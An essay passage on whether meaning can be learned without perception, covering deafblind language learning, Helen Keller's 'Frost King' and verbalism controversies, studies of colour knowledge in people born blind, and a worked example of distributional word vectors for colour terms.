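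Suvorov himself continued to defend Ilyenkov, with some reason, since four deafblind students had completed a university course with the help of the teaching at Zagorsk. But the critics were right about the evidence. Suvorov's degree shows that someone who already has a language can keep and extend it by touch after losing both sight and hearing. It is very limited evidence of how a language begins. Meshcheryakov's records of younger children such as Julia, who was deafblind from two and a half, are less impressive than the graduates' achievements but better evidence on that question.

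### A language made for touch

Until recently, deafblind people learned languages that other people had made for the ear or the eye. That began to change in Seattle in 2007. *From Contact to Conversation* (Gagne and Broadway, 2025) traces the change to a shortage of interpreters at the city's DeafBlind Service Center. Broadway is DeafBlind (many people write the word with capitals, as the name of a community). Meetings at the centre had run through interpreters, usually two for each DeafBlind person, with a third person to help with getting around. The shortage arose after the centre appointed its first DeafBlind director and more DeafBlind people came to work there. The staff decided to do without interpreters and talk to each other directly.

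Most of the group knew American Sign Language (ASL), which works badly by touch. The signs for "mother" and "father" differ only in whether the hand is at the chin or the forehead, and someone feeling the hand can't easily tell which. ASL also shows questions and emotions on the face, which the listener isn't touching. So the group began to sign on the listener's body instead of in the air, a way of communicating now called protactile. A speaker talking about Juan might tap the listener's shoulder, and from then on that shoulder stands for Juan. "Mother" became a hand closing on the listener's arm or leg, "father" a hand opening, and the two in a row mean "parents". The listener's free hand taps to show agreement, squeezes for surprise, or scratches lightly for laughter.

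Linguists have found a good deal of structure in protactile, a language that deafblind people speak through touch. A description can take four hands, two from each person, and each hand has a regular job. In *The Grammatical Incorporation of Demonstratives in an Emerging Tactile Language*, Edwards and Brentari (2021) distinguish several kinds of tap. One directs attention to an object in reach, such as a mixing bowl. Another refers back to something already mentioned, much as "that one" does in English. Speakers use a third to ask the listener to hold a hand in a certain shape, so that the speaker can stir in it as if it were the bowl.

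Protactile is good evidence that people can use a full language with each other through touch. It still borrows words from ASL and English, as every young language borrows from its neighbours. Gagne and Broadway review a brain-imaging study that found activity in the usual left-hemisphere language areas of protactile users, much as in sighted ASL users.

Protactile is much weaker evidence that someone could learn a first language entirely through touch, since the adults who use it already knew at least one other language. Five of Edwards and Brentari's six participants had seen a sign language before the age of five. The sixth, who was born blind and had felt signing by touch from birth, is the most interesting of the six for the grounding debate.

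Gagne and Broadway have begun to work with children. In one study, a DeafBlind teacher visited a DeafBlind toddler twice a week for four months. In thirteen minutes of video from the last month, the researchers counted more than 300 touches, and the boy had started to use one of the attention-getting taps. The teacher often sat with a leg or shoulder against his, and he would rest the sole of his foot on her thigh while they played. Many deafblind children dislike people touching them, and Gagne and Broadway suspect this is partly because sighted adults tend to grab their hands without warning.

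### What helped, and who is missing from the record

The people who got furthest mostly had some early contact with language, even if they only heard it for their first eighteen months, and they had partners who answered in a form they could perceive. Carl's signs became useful when he could ask for a book and get it. Brace learned in a house full of signers, and protactile developed among people trying to work together day to day. Remaining sight or hearing surely helps, but it did little for Carl until someone used it to talk with him. Nobody can say how much each condition contributes, because they tend to occur together. A family that notices its child's needs early is also likely to find a good teacher.

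The samples are tiny. Chomsky studied three people, Edwards and Brentari studied six, and *Study of the Tactual Reception of Sign Language* (1995) had ten, all experienced signers. Villwock and Grin found that research on deafblindness has mostly covered single cases or people who went blind late. Meshcheryakov thought that no two deafblind children develop at the same rate or reach the same level, which makes any average over so few people hard to interpret.

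They are also samples of people who succeeded. American schools taught Tadoma widely in the early and middle twentieth century, but when Rosenblum met Joy, Joy thought that about ten people in the country still used it. Braille devices, cochlear implants and a preference for signing explain some of the decline. Nobody seems to have counted the children who tried Tadoma and never mastered it. The British charity Sense warns that Tadoma takes years of practice and is not always accurate. The causes of deafblindness have changed too. Bridgman, Keller and Caswell lost their sight and hearing to infections that left their minds intact. Rosenblum notes that deafblindness is now rarer and often comes with cognitive disabilities, so a lower success rate today would not mean that teaching had got worse.

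The recorded cases show that deafblind people can master a language, but not how many deafblind children would do so if they all had good teaching. The evidence is strong for people who lost their sight and hearing at around eighteen months. For people deafblind from birth, it rests on a handful of cases, including some people with partial sight. Nobody appears to have documented the most informative case, which would be a child born totally deaf and blind, with no other disability, whose family used a tactile language fluently with her from her first weeks.

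## The charge that Helen Keller's words about colour and sound were empty

Keller had mastered English by any ordinary standard, but critics doubted that she meant anything by much of it. She wrote freely about sunsets, birdsong and autumn leaves, though she could neither see nor hear them. In *How Helen Keller Learned to Write*, Ozick counts at least three rounds of public disbelief, when Keller was eleven, twenty-three and fifty-two. People now make much the same complaint about language models, that they may be fluent but only repeat what others have said.

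### The "Frost King"

In October 1891, at home in Alabama, eleven-year-old Keller spent about two weeks writing a story in Braille as a birthday present for Michael Anagnos, who had succeeded Howe as director of Perkins. Anne Sullivan's account of the family's reaction appears in the American Foundation for the Blind's *Literary Style*, a chapter by Keller's editor, John Macy. The family could not understand how Keller had described its scenes without sight, and they asked where she had read the story. She told them she had not read it and that it was her own.

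The magazine *Mentor* printed Keller's "The Frost King" in January 1892. A Virginia paper, the *Goodson Gazette*, pointed out that Margaret Canby had published a very similar tale in 1873, seven years before Keller was born. Both stories explain why leaves change colour in autumn. King Frost sends his fairies to Santa Claus with a load of jewels, the fairies dawdle, and the sun melts the jewels over the trees. Canby's *The Frost Fairies* puts the king in "a cold country far to the North", and Keller's king also has a palace to the north.

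Sullivan had never heard of Canby's book. A friend, Sophia Hopkins, had owned a copy in 1888, when Keller and Sullivan spent the summer at her house in Massachusetts. Hopkins read to Keller that August while Sullivan was away resting. She could not remember this particular story, but she was confident that she had read to Keller from the book. Keller was eight and had been learning English for less than eighteen months. She must have taken in the story through her palm, letter by letter, and three years later she wrote it out again with no memory of having encountered it. When Sullivan read Canby's stories to her in March 1892, Keller recognised them as her own and wondered how anyone could have printed them before she was born.

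Perkins held an inquiry. Keller recalled in her autobiography that a "court of investigation" of teachers and officers sent Sullivan out of the room and then cross-questioned Keller. By her account, Anagnos believed her for about two years before he changed his mind. The Nation's *Written in Memory* gives his eventual verdict that "Helen Keller is a living lie." The school's interests probably made things worse. *Education as Spectacle* (Goldstein, 2024) explains that Perkins had always courted the public for money and sympathy, so its directors were acutely sensitive to public opinion.

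Deliberate fraud is unlikely. In the 1892 article *Is Helen Keller A Fraud?*, Williams argued that her teachers would have been stupid to pass off a published story as hers, since someone was almost certain to notice. He also found the same verbal memory in most of her other writing. In one letter, she described the birds in her front yard, with "the robin jerking his spasmodic throat" and an oriole like a flake of fire. Both phrases come from a poem by Oliver Wendell Holmes. Keller changed the order of his birds, left out his canary and added a mockingbird and a wren, so she was doing more than reciting, though she could not have checked whether an oriole looks like a flake of fire.

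She never quite got over the affair. For a long time she spelled out the sentences of her letters again and again, even those to her mother, to make sure she had not read them somewhere. She admitted that she could not always tell her own thoughts from other people's, because what she read became "the very substance and texture of my mind".

Keller's readers, like Keller herself, could not always tell when her words came from other writers. In a 1908 book, she wrote that for her "branched thoughts, instead of pines," sway and rustle on the mountain ridges. Roger Shattuck, in a 2004 essay for The New York Review of Books, took this as an intuitive description of neurons at work. In a subsequent exchange of letters (Vendler and Shattuck, 2004), the Harvard critic Helen Vendler pointed out that Keller was paraphrasing Keats's "Ode to Psyche". Shattuck thanked her but kept his interpretation.

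*The Nation* asks whether everything Keller said might have been a feat of memory, and whether her education amounted to a program for an artificial intelligence, but one of its own examples suggests that she could reason for herself. When Keller's mother told her that her grandfather was dead, she asked whether her father had shot him, and said she would eat her grandfather for dinner. Sullivan explained that Keller knew of death only from the partridges and deer her father shot for food. Nobody had read that reply to her. She had drawn a reasonable but wrong conclusion from the little she knew.

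### Verbalism

Someone who composes every sentence herself may still use words that mean nothing to her. Bedny et al. (2019) connect this suspicion to the British empiricists, who concluded that blind and sighted people must have very different concepts. Early educational psychologists called blind people's words for colour and light "verbalisms", because they thought the words were meaningless to the people using them.

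Keller's two best-known critics on this point were blind themselves. Pierre Villey, a French scholar of Montaigne who lost his sight at four, thought that Keller was fooled by her own vocabulary and that much of her pleasure in the arts was auto-suggestion. Thomas Cutsforth, an American psychologist, went blind at about eleven and spent the next seven years at a school for the blind, according to the American Foundation for the Blind's *Research Bulletin* (1966).

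*Verbalism and Affective Meaning* (DeMott, 1969) describes Cutsforth's 1932 attempt to measure verbalism. Cutsforth read 40 words to each of 39 totally blind pupils and asked for some quality of the thing named. The 13 pupils who had once been able to see gave visual answers 65 per cent of the time. The 26 born blind did so 48.2 per cent of the time, or in roughly 500 of their 1,040 answers. Visual answers were most common where everyday speech already joins the thing and the quality, as in "snow-white" and "coal-black". Answers drawn from hearing or touch were not very varied, and words like "twitter" and "warble" were rare.

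Cutsforth was right that the pupils born blind, at least, had learned these answers from language, but it doesn't follow that the answers were empty. Snow is white, and a sighted child asked to name a quality of snow might well say so too. Cutsforth tested only blind pupils, so his figures cannot show whether sighted children would have answered differently.

Nolan repeated Cutsforth's experiment in 1960 and got far fewer visual answers. He suspected that Cutsforth's instructions had encouraged such answers, so he asked a second group just for the first word that came to mind, but the two groups did not differ significantly. Another researcher, Lowenfeld, attributed the decline to schools that had heeded Cutsforth's warning and were giving pupils more to touch and hear. That is plausible, but comparing two studies nearly thirty years apart can't confirm it.

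DeMott used a different measure of verbalism, Harley's 1963 count of the things a child could define but not recognise when handed them. He then asked 41 blind, 41 partially sighted and 61 sighted pupils to rate 15 words on scales such as good to bad. The three groups gave the words much the same emotional meaning, as did blind pupils with high and low verbalism scores. DeMott concluded that blind children learn meanings largely from links between words, as Dokecki had argued in *Verbalism and the Blind* (1966). His experiment supports only part of that conclusion, because a child can know that a word has pleasant associations and still know very little about the thing it names.

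In *The Blind in School and Society* (1933), Cutsforth asked whether schools forced blind children into a world of unreality by pushing them towards goals set for sighted people. He thought Keller was a victim of this, and that her visual imagery implied "a birthright sold for a mess of verbiage" (quoted by Koffler Arts).

Cutsforth's standard for meaning was too strict. DeMott reports that Cutsforth thought many abstract words were equally meaningless to sighted people, because they too refer to things beyond experience. If so, sighted people mean nothing when they talk about justice or infinity, and Keller's colour words are no emptier than those.

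### Keller's defence

Keller had answered this kind of criticism in *The World I Live In* (1908), a quarter of a century before Cutsforth made it. She notes that people called her knowledge second-hand, and much of her answer relies on analogies with touch and smell. For example, the half-dozen roses near her all smelled of rose but not all alike, and from this she guessed what a shade of colour is.

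Keller had much more access to sound than to colour. She could feel a rooster crow, a musician tune his violin, and a soprano sing a low note as she read the singer's lips with her fingers. The same vibrations reach a hearing person's ear, so she perceived part of what she wrote about. She could feel the warmth of sunlight on her skin, but not whether the light was red or blue.

She also claimed a right to the common language. Sighted writers call a face patient or strong, and she saw no reason not to say the same of a hand. Everyone who says "I see my mistake" is using a metaphor, and deafblind people have no separate set of metaphors. The psychologist and philosopher William James liked this argument and wrote to her that everyone's relations with the remote and hidden parts of the world are "mostly verbal".

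This strongly defends Keller's use of the words, but it is weaker support for the claim that she knew what colours are like. At times she relied on the idea that a deafblind child inherits a mind "measured to five senses", which somehow supplies the missing colour, but she gave no evidence for it. Elsewhere she was more careful, writing that her sympathy with other people's delight in what they see was worth keeping "even if the idea on which I base it prove erroneous."

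In the book, Keller also describes her mind before language. "Before my teacher came to me, I did not know that I am", she wrote, and she dated her consciousness from learning the words "I" and "me". She remembered shutting the window when she smelled rain, but insisted that this was association, not thought. James told her that he was "quite disconcerted" by this account.

There are good reasons to doubt this account. Keller was describing her early childhood some twenty years later, in a language she did not have at the time, and she warned that people misremember their first impressions. She also recalled wanting ice cream, tasting it on her tongue, and making a sign for the freezer that her mother understood. She was asking for something that was not there, which is more than reacting to what she felt.

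### One passage on colour

Keller's chapter on analogies contains her fullest account of what colour words meant to her. She understands how scarlet can differ from crimson, she writes, because an orange does not smell like a grapefruit. When her cheeks feel hot she knows that she is red. Association makes her call white pure and green exuberant, and red suggests love, shame or strength. She thinks of objects as coloured because Sullivan had always described them to her that way. These statements have different sources:

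| What Keller wrote | Testimony | Analogy | Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet differs from crimson as orange differs from grapefruit | That both are kinds of red | What it is like for two similar things to differ | None |
| Hot cheeks are red | That blushing faces redden | None, since she felt the heat directly | None |
| White is pure, green exuberant | That snow is white and leaves are green | Perhaps the feel of spring growth, for green | Most of it |
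| Objects have colours | Sullivan's descriptions | None | None |

The fruit analogy gave Keller a way to imagine a small difference between colours, but she could not have learned from the smell of an orange that scarlet is close to crimson and far from green. She had to learn that from other people, through language, before she could look for two smells that differed by about as much as scarlet and crimson.

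She could also connect some of what she was told to her own bodily sensations. The link between red and shame is a literary convention, but she could feel the heat of a blush.

### Three separate faults

Keller's critics did not distinguish between copying a text, using a word without being able to infer anything from it, and using a word without having had the experience it describes. A person can do any one of these without doing the others.

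Copying is the easiest to prove. It takes a source, closely matching wording, and a chance for the writer to have encountered the source, and "The Frost King" has all three. But people can understand what they copy. Someone could have tested Keller's understanding by asking what would have happened to the leaves if the fairies had gone straight to Santa Claus. To answer that they would have stayed green, she would have needed to follow the story, not just remember its words. Nobody seems to have recorded a question like that. Canby did notice that Keller had added details of her own that fit the story, and thought they improved it.

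Someone might use "crimson" correctly in a sentence without knowing that a crimson coat is red. To detect this, a researcher has to ask questions whose answers the speaker is unlikely to have heard, and check that the answers are correct and consistent. Cutsforth's experiment could not do that because it ended after one answer. A pupil who said "white" for snow may not have known that snow is lighter in colour than coal. Keller's essays are better evidence because she explained her reasoning at length, but she chose the topics and had read a great deal about them. Researchers have since asked blind adults suitable questions.

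Keller's lack of visual experience was never really in dispute, since her medical history establishes it, apart from whatever nineteen months of sight had left behind. Testing how this limited her would require a task that depends on seeing, such as picking the crimson thread out of a box of reds, and she would have failed it. When people asked her the colour of their coats, she would feel the cloth and guess "black". That is good evidence that she understood colour words only in part, which Chalmers would also expect, but it does not show that her colour words were meaningless.

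Cutsforth's complaint about schools does not depend on his theory of meaning. A blind child who can say that a lemon is yellow, but would not recognise one by touch, has missed something her teachers could easily have taught her.

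## What people born blind know about colour and appearance

Keller's critics judged her colour words by her essays, and Cutsforth judged his pupils by single answers. Psychologists have since run controlled experiments of a kind missing from the record of deafblind pupils. They can recruit twenty or more adults blind from birth and ask them the same questions as sighted people of similar age and education.

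Colour is especially useful here because it has no counterpart in touch or hearing. A blind child can feel the shape of a cup and put her arms around a dog to find out how big it is, but she can learn that grass is green only from language, or by reasoning from what language has taught her. Keller was in much the same position. Her deafness limited how much talk about colour reached her, but hearing would not have given her any experience of colour.

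### Locke's marigold

The English philosopher John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that no amount of explanation could make a blind person understand light and colour. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) describes his example of a blind man who learns that marigolds are yellow and can repeat the fact, but may think "yellow" is the word for a marigold's texture. If Locke was right, blind people can learn facts about colours without understanding what the facts are about.

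Five centuries earlier, the Andalusian philosopher Ibn Tufayl had expected people born blind to know more about colour. In *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness*, Bedny and Saxe quote his story of a blind man who gains his sight and walks through his town. The colours match what people had told him and nothing looks wrong, though he has a new visual world and is overjoyed.

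Both philosophers thought that a blind person lacks the experience of colour. They disagreed about how much she can know without it, and this question can be tested.

### Looking with the hands

In 1985 the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman published a study of a blind girl called Kelli. *There's more to “sparkle” than meets the eye* (Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues, 2019) summarises some of its results. At four, Kelli held out her hands when someone told her to look, and hid an object in her pocket when someone asked her to make sure her mother couldn't see it. She evidently knew that her mother looked at things differently from the way she did.

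Kelli also understood that colours belong to physical things, and that sighted people could perceive them but she could not. This is good evidence against Locke, since a child who thought yellow was a texture would expect to feel it. According to Kim and her co-authors, Kelli also knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green.

Blind children begin to use "look" and "see" at about the same age as sighted children. Landau and Gleitman thought that grammar helps both groups learn these verbs. For example, people say "look at a dog" but not "see at a dog", so a child can learn from the sentences alone that the two verbs differ. They also asked an adult blind from birth to define twenty verbs connected with sight, and found that she had learned some fine distinctions. She explained that to notice something is to perceive and understand it as well as see it, and that a person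 could sit on a rocking chair without noticing its colour.

### The colour wheel in words

Hardly anyone can describe what orange looks like, but sighted people know that it is more like red than blue. Researchers therefore often ask people to judge how similar colour words are instead of defining them. A computer then places the words on a map, with similar ones close together. Sighted people's answers produce a ring that runs from red through orange and yellow round to violet, which is next to red.

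Marmor (1978), Shepard and Cooper (1992), and Saysani and colleagues (2018) all gave blind people tasks of this kind. On average, blind people's answers also resemble a colour wheel, but individuals vary more than sighted people do, from close matches to large departures. The American Scholar's *Describing a Visual World Without Vision* reports that when Marmor asked her early-blind participants how they knew so much, they mentioned "chance conversations" about things like rubies and sunsets, and advice on how to dress to please sighted people.

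Shepard and Cooper also tested people with red-green colour blindness. These participants' judgements of colour words formed the usual colour wheel, even though their judgements of the colours they saw did not. They had apparently learned from other speakers how the words relate to each other.

Blind people learn looser associations with colour too. Saysani and colleagues found that blind people rate colours on scales such as cold to hot or unripe to ripe much as sighted people do. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (2018) that early-blind people, like sighted people, think red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly.

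### Verbs of seeing and shining

Bedny and her colleagues used the same method on verbs, with far more questions. They asked 25 adults blind from birth and 22 sighted adults to rate the similarity of 2,041 pairs of verbs on a scale from 1 to 7. The verbs described seeing, touching, finding things out, giving off light, making sounds and moving. The survey took each person six to eight hours, spread over several weeks. It included vegetable names presented as verbs ("to carrot") to catch anyone who had stopped paying attention.

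The researchers also collected ratings from 266 sighted people online, which let them check whether blind people differed from this large group any more than other sighted people did. The blind group and the smaller sighted group matched the online group almost equally well. For verbs of seeing, the blind group's average ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the online group's, compared with 0.84 for the smaller sighted group. For verbs of light, the correlations were 0.93 for the blind group and 0.91 for the smaller sighted group.

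Like sighted participants, blind participants separated brief looks ("peek", "glance") from long, intense ones ("stare", "gawk"). Both groups arranged light verbs by brightness and steadiness, with "blaze" brighter than "glow", and "flash" and "twinkle" less steady than either. Blind participants' ratings of these verbs, unlike their colour judgements, varied no more from person to person than sighted participants' did.

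The blind participants were highly educated, most commonly to master's level, so they may have known more than blind people in general. They may also have rated the words from how people use them together, without thinking about what the words mean. Bedny and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because blind and sighted people use the same brain regions to draw inferences from sentences about seeing. Researchers still disagree about how much of this knowledge comes from word statistics. Questions about situations participants have probably never heard described test this better.

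*Contribution of first-person sensory experience to thinking about seeing* tested what blind people know about vision. Eighteen blind and eighteen sighted adults heard about someone looking at another person and judged what the observer would be able to tell. Both groups thought that hair colour would be easier to make out than eye colour, and that the observer would learn more from close up or with more time. The blind participants' judgements varied more than the sighted participants', but as a group they had a good idea of how seeing works.

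### Animal appearance

Kim, Elli and Bedny compared two ways that blind people could learn what animals look like. One is by remembering descriptions, such as "elephants are grey". If blind people mainly do this, they should know most about whatever is easiest to describe. The other is by inferring an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers without hearing a robin described. If blind people mainly learn this way, they should do best on features that go with an animal's kind, even if those features are hard to put into words.

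The researchers recruited 20 adults blind from birth at a National Federation of the Blind convention in Florida and compared them with two sighted groups, 20 people tested in person and 35 tested online. In the main task, participants received cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, and sorted them into piles by shape, then skin texture, then colour. The sighted participants also described their piles. The researchers scored a property as easier to put into words when people used fewer words and agreed on them.

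| Property | Ease of description (0 to 1) | Correlation of a sighted person's piles with the sighted group's | Correlation of a blind person's piles with the sighted group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

Colour was by far the easiest property to describe, but blind and sighted people agreed on it least. Sighted participants grouped polar bears, sheep and swans as white animals, and pigs and flamingos as pink ones. Blind participants did not form these colour groups. Shape was the hardest property to describe, but the difference between blind and sighted participants on shape was not statistically reliable.

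This result is hard to explain if blind people mostly memorise descriptions. Their mistakes suggest that they instead infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, 65 per cent of sighted participants chose the parrot, but 63 per cent of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Asked whether animals had skin, scales, feathers or fur, 30 per cent of blind participants said that elephants had fur and 50 per cent said that hippos did. These were sensible guesses, since most land mammals have fur.

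This kind of reasoning sometimes gives a more accurate answer than sight. In the case of sharks, 55 per cent of blind participants said that they have scales, while 75 per cent of sighted participants said that they have skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

Blind participants also knew more about broad groups than about particular animals. Fifteen of the 20 blind participants knew that elephants are bigger than rhinos, compared with 19 of the 20 sighted people tested in person. Both groups knew that elephants and giraffes are taller than lions and kangaroos. But only the sighted group consistently ranked giraffes above elephants in height, or bears above cows in size.

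Kim and her co-authors think that blind people did worst on colour because it is a poor guide to what kind of animal something is. Polar bears, swans and sheep are all white but have little else in common. They concede that Locke offers another explanation. He thought a blind person could learn a statue's shape from a description, because she knows shapes by touch, but could not learn its colour. On his view, "round" means the same to blind and sighted people, but a blind person who is told that something is "white" learns only that two words go together.

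Locke's explanation does not account for the blind people who said elephants have fur. They know what fur feels like, so they understood the word but didn't know that elephants aren't furry. In the same way, a blind person could understand a colour word without knowing which things are that colour. To find out whether blind people understand colour, researchers had to ask questions that don't depend on remembering the colours of particular things.

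### Bananas and invented gems

In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Bedny and two colleagues compared how blind and sighted adults understand colour. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes their three experiments, with 20 adults blind from birth and 19 sighted adults. The researchers used three kinds of object: natural things, such as strawberries; manufactured things whose colour has a purpose, such as stop signs; and manufactured things whose colour has none, such as books.

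Researchers first asked blind and sighted participants for a common colour of each object. Nearly every sighted participant said that bananas were yellow, but only half of the blind participants did. The researchers then asked how likely two objects of the same kind were to have the same colour. Both groups thought two strawberries or two stop signs would probably match, and two books probably would not.

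As a check, participants also judged whether two people would use an object for the same purpose. Both groups showed the opposite pattern, rating manufactured things high and natural things low. Blind participants were therefore not just following a rule that natural things are always alike.

In the second experiment, participants imagined exploring a remote island whose people had objects unknown to the outside world, so nobody could have heard about the objects' colours before. Participants might be told about a green gem called an "Enly", which the islanders used for power, or a yellow device called a "Kanpa", used for spraying chemicals in the home. Then they judged whether the next one they found would be the same colour. The blind and sighted groups again gave similar answers. Both expected gems and other natural things to match, and manufactured things to match if their colour had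 a purpose. The groups' answers were slightly closer than for real objects, where blind participants were a little less sure that natural things would match.

In the third experiment, participants explained why things have the colours they do. For natural things, about a third of each group said they just are that way, and a similar share described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For manufactured things whose colour has a purpose, about half of each group mentioned convention, and a quarter said the colour made the object easier to see.

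Blind participants could give a sensible explanation for an object's colour even when they had the colour wrong. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) describes a participant who thought polar bears were black and explained that this helped them absorb heat and stay warm. The participant was right that dark surfaces absorb more heat from sunlight.

According to the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Bedny concluded that conversation conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary colour facts. Locke predicted the reverse. The island experiment is rather weak evidence by itself, since someone could answer many of its questions knowing little about colour except that it is a property of objects. But together with the explanations about visibility and heat, it makes Locke's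 view hard to maintain.

### Differences that remain

Even when blind people know a colour fact, they may make less use of it. Connolly and colleagues found in 2007 that most of their blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables. But the blind participants relied less on colour than sighted people did when judging how similar the foods were overall.

Other differences show up when people cannot use words. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025) gave 30 blind and 30 sighted Turkish speakers six seconds to mime each word in a series. The two groups were equally likely to produce a gesture for things people handle, such as spoons. Blind participants were less likely to produce one for animals or for large things such as bridges, and they less often drew an outline in the air or acted as the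 animal. When the participants listed features in words, the two groups' lists had much in common but differed in the finer details, especially for animals. The gestures probably show gaps in knowledge that the word lists don't, because a person can say that a bridge crosses a river without any idea of its outline.

Blind people sometimes rely more on their other senses. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) had 17 early-blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers rate 100 nouns from 0 to 5 for how strongly people experience the thing through each sense. Vision ratings did not differ significantly, averaging 4.09 for blind participants and 4.36 for sighted participants. Blind participants gave higher ratings for touch, 3.35 against 2.74, and did so for every category except animals. Because the researchers asked what "people" experience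 rather than what the participants experienced themselves, the blind participants' vision ratings measure how well they know what sighted people experience.

The effects of missing a sense are easier to see in small children. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used parents' reports to compare the words produced by 36 toddlers blind from birth and 72 sighted toddlers with vocabularies of the same size. The blind children were less likely to say highly visual words such as "blue" or "see", though some did before the age of two. Similarly, deaf children who signed were less likely than hearing children to produce words such as "hear".

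Blindness therefore seems to delay these words without preventing children from learning them. The blind toddlers were about eight months older on average than sighted toddlers with equally large vocabularies, so their language was developing more slowly overall. Deaf children who got access to language late, because they had to wait for a cochlear implant or for their parents to learn to sign, were also less likely to produce words of any kind. This fits the record of deafblind children, many of whom had very little language they could perceive.

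Deaf adults know a good deal about sound. In a study that Campbell and colleagues describe, deaf signers felt recorded sounds as vibrations and could describe 95 per cent of them. Like Keller with her rooster and violin, they had some physical contact with the sounds. Blind people have no such contact with colour, so their knowledge of it is better evidence of what people can learn from language alone.

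### Evidence from the brain

Brain imaging offers some evidence that blind and sighted people represent the same knowledge of colour differently. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (Dutriaux and Bottini, 2025) summarises two studies of how the brain represents similarities between colours. In sighted people, activity in a colour-processing region of the visual cortex reflected which colours are alike. In blind people, only activity in regions associated with abstract knowledge did so. Both groups know that red is close to orange, but sighted people's knowledge seems to draw partly on the visual system.

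Blind and sighted people appear similar in many other respects. In *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, 21 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people compared words in a brain scanner. The blind participants' brains responded distinctively to the names of animals, and their responses to verbs such as "sparkle" resembled those of sighted people.

Blind people also don't seem to treat visual words as purely abstract. Campbell and her co-authors cite a study in which blind adults' brains responded differently to "rainbow" than to either "freedom", which nobody can perceive, or "rain", which blind people can feel and hear. These findings are correlational, and a difference in where the brain stores something doesn't by itself show a difference in meaning.

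Dutriaux and Bottini tried to go beyond correlation with a memory experiment. Blind and sighted adults learned phrases such as "to take a guitar" and "to see a guitar" with their hands either resting on a table or held behind their backs. Both groups remembered phrases about actions less well with their hands behind them. Hand position affected memory for phrases about seeing in the blind group only, which suggests that blind adults, like Kelli, connect seeing with their hands. But they remembered these phrases better with their hands behind their backs, the opposite of what the researchers predicted. This reversal is unexplained, so the experiment is better evidence that a connection exists than of how it works.

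### How far language replaces sight

Blind people's knowledge of colour has fairly consistent gaps. They learn how colours relate to each other, what colours are for, and when things of the same kind will match, but they often miss particular facts, such as the colour of a banana, and finer details of appearance. A likely reason is that someone who has missed one conversation about stop signs can infer much of what she missed from other conversations about roads, danger and visibility, but she can't infer from any general principle that flamingos are pink.

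Ibn Tufayl's prediction has therefore proved more accurate than Locke's, but he was too optimistic about the details. If they gained sight, many of the blind people in the banana experiment would find that something in his town looked different from what they had expected.

This is strong evidence against claim 2, that meaning cannot be learned from text alone, if the claim is about individual colour words. Blind people learned what "yellow" means well enough to reason about new yellow things without ever perceiving the colour. But they learned it through conversation, and they already knew from their other senses about surfaces, heat and hiding things from their mothers. The results are therefore compatible with Harnad's view, but they show that the directly grounded words need not include colour words.

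None of the experiments measured the experience of seeing yellow, and a blind person could answer every question in them perfectly without having it. A researcher quoted in Neuroscience News' *Making Sense of How the Blind 'See' Color* compares blind people's knowledge of red with sighted people's knowledge of quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons, which sighted people also know only from language. The comparison works well for how blind people learn the word but less well for what they lack, because nobody has ever seen a quark, while most of the people who teach a blind child the word "red" have seen red. Her understanding of the word is incomplete in a way that theirs is not (claim 4).

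## What models trained on text recover about the perceptible world

A text-only model lacks the touch, hearing and movement that help people born blind make sense of talk about colour. But many of the people who wrote its training text could see, and researchers have tested how much of the visible and touchable world a model can reconstruct from their words. Most of these tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models have long overtaken them, so the pattern of what the older models got right and wrong is more useful than their largely outdated scores.

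### How word counts can carry colour

A model gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, such as "tea" and "coffee". Griffin, Wahab and Newell (2013) proposed in *Distributional Learning of Appearance* that words for things that look alike also tend to occur in similar contexts, which would let a learner pick up some facts about appearance from text.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this could work for colour. Suppose someone goes through a pile of books and counts how often four colour words occur near "fire", "leaf" and "sea":

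| | Near "fire" | Near "leaf" | Near "sea" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 32 | 8 | 8 | 48 |
| orange | 16 | 6 | 2 | 24 |
| green | 8 | 32 | 8 | 48 |
| blue | 16 | 26 | 54 | 96 |

The raw counts are misleading because some words are common everywhere. "Orange" and "blue" both occur near "fire" 16 times, but "blue" is four times as common overall. Comparing each count with the count expected by chance corrects for this. Each context has 72 of the 216 occurrences, or a third, so by chance a third of each colour word's total would fall near "fire", which is 8 for "orange" and 32 for "blue". "Orange" therefore occurs near "fire" twice as often as expected, and "blue" half as often.

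The association score is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio:

association score = log₂(observed count ÷ expected count)

A word scores 1 if it occurs twice as often as expected, 0 if it occurs as often as expected, and −1 if it occurs half as often as expected.

| | "fire" | "leaf" | "sea" |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| orange | 1 | −0.42 | −2 |
| green | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| blue | −1 | −0.30 | 0.75 |

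Each row is now a vector, and cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way, from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). It is the sum of the products of matching scores, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared scores. For "red" and "orange", the products add up to 1 + 0.42 + 2 = 3.42 and the lengths are 1.73 and 2.27, so the similarity is 3.42 ÷ (1.73 × 2.27) = 0.87. For "red" and "green", the similarity is −1 ÷ (1.73 × 1.73) = −0.33.

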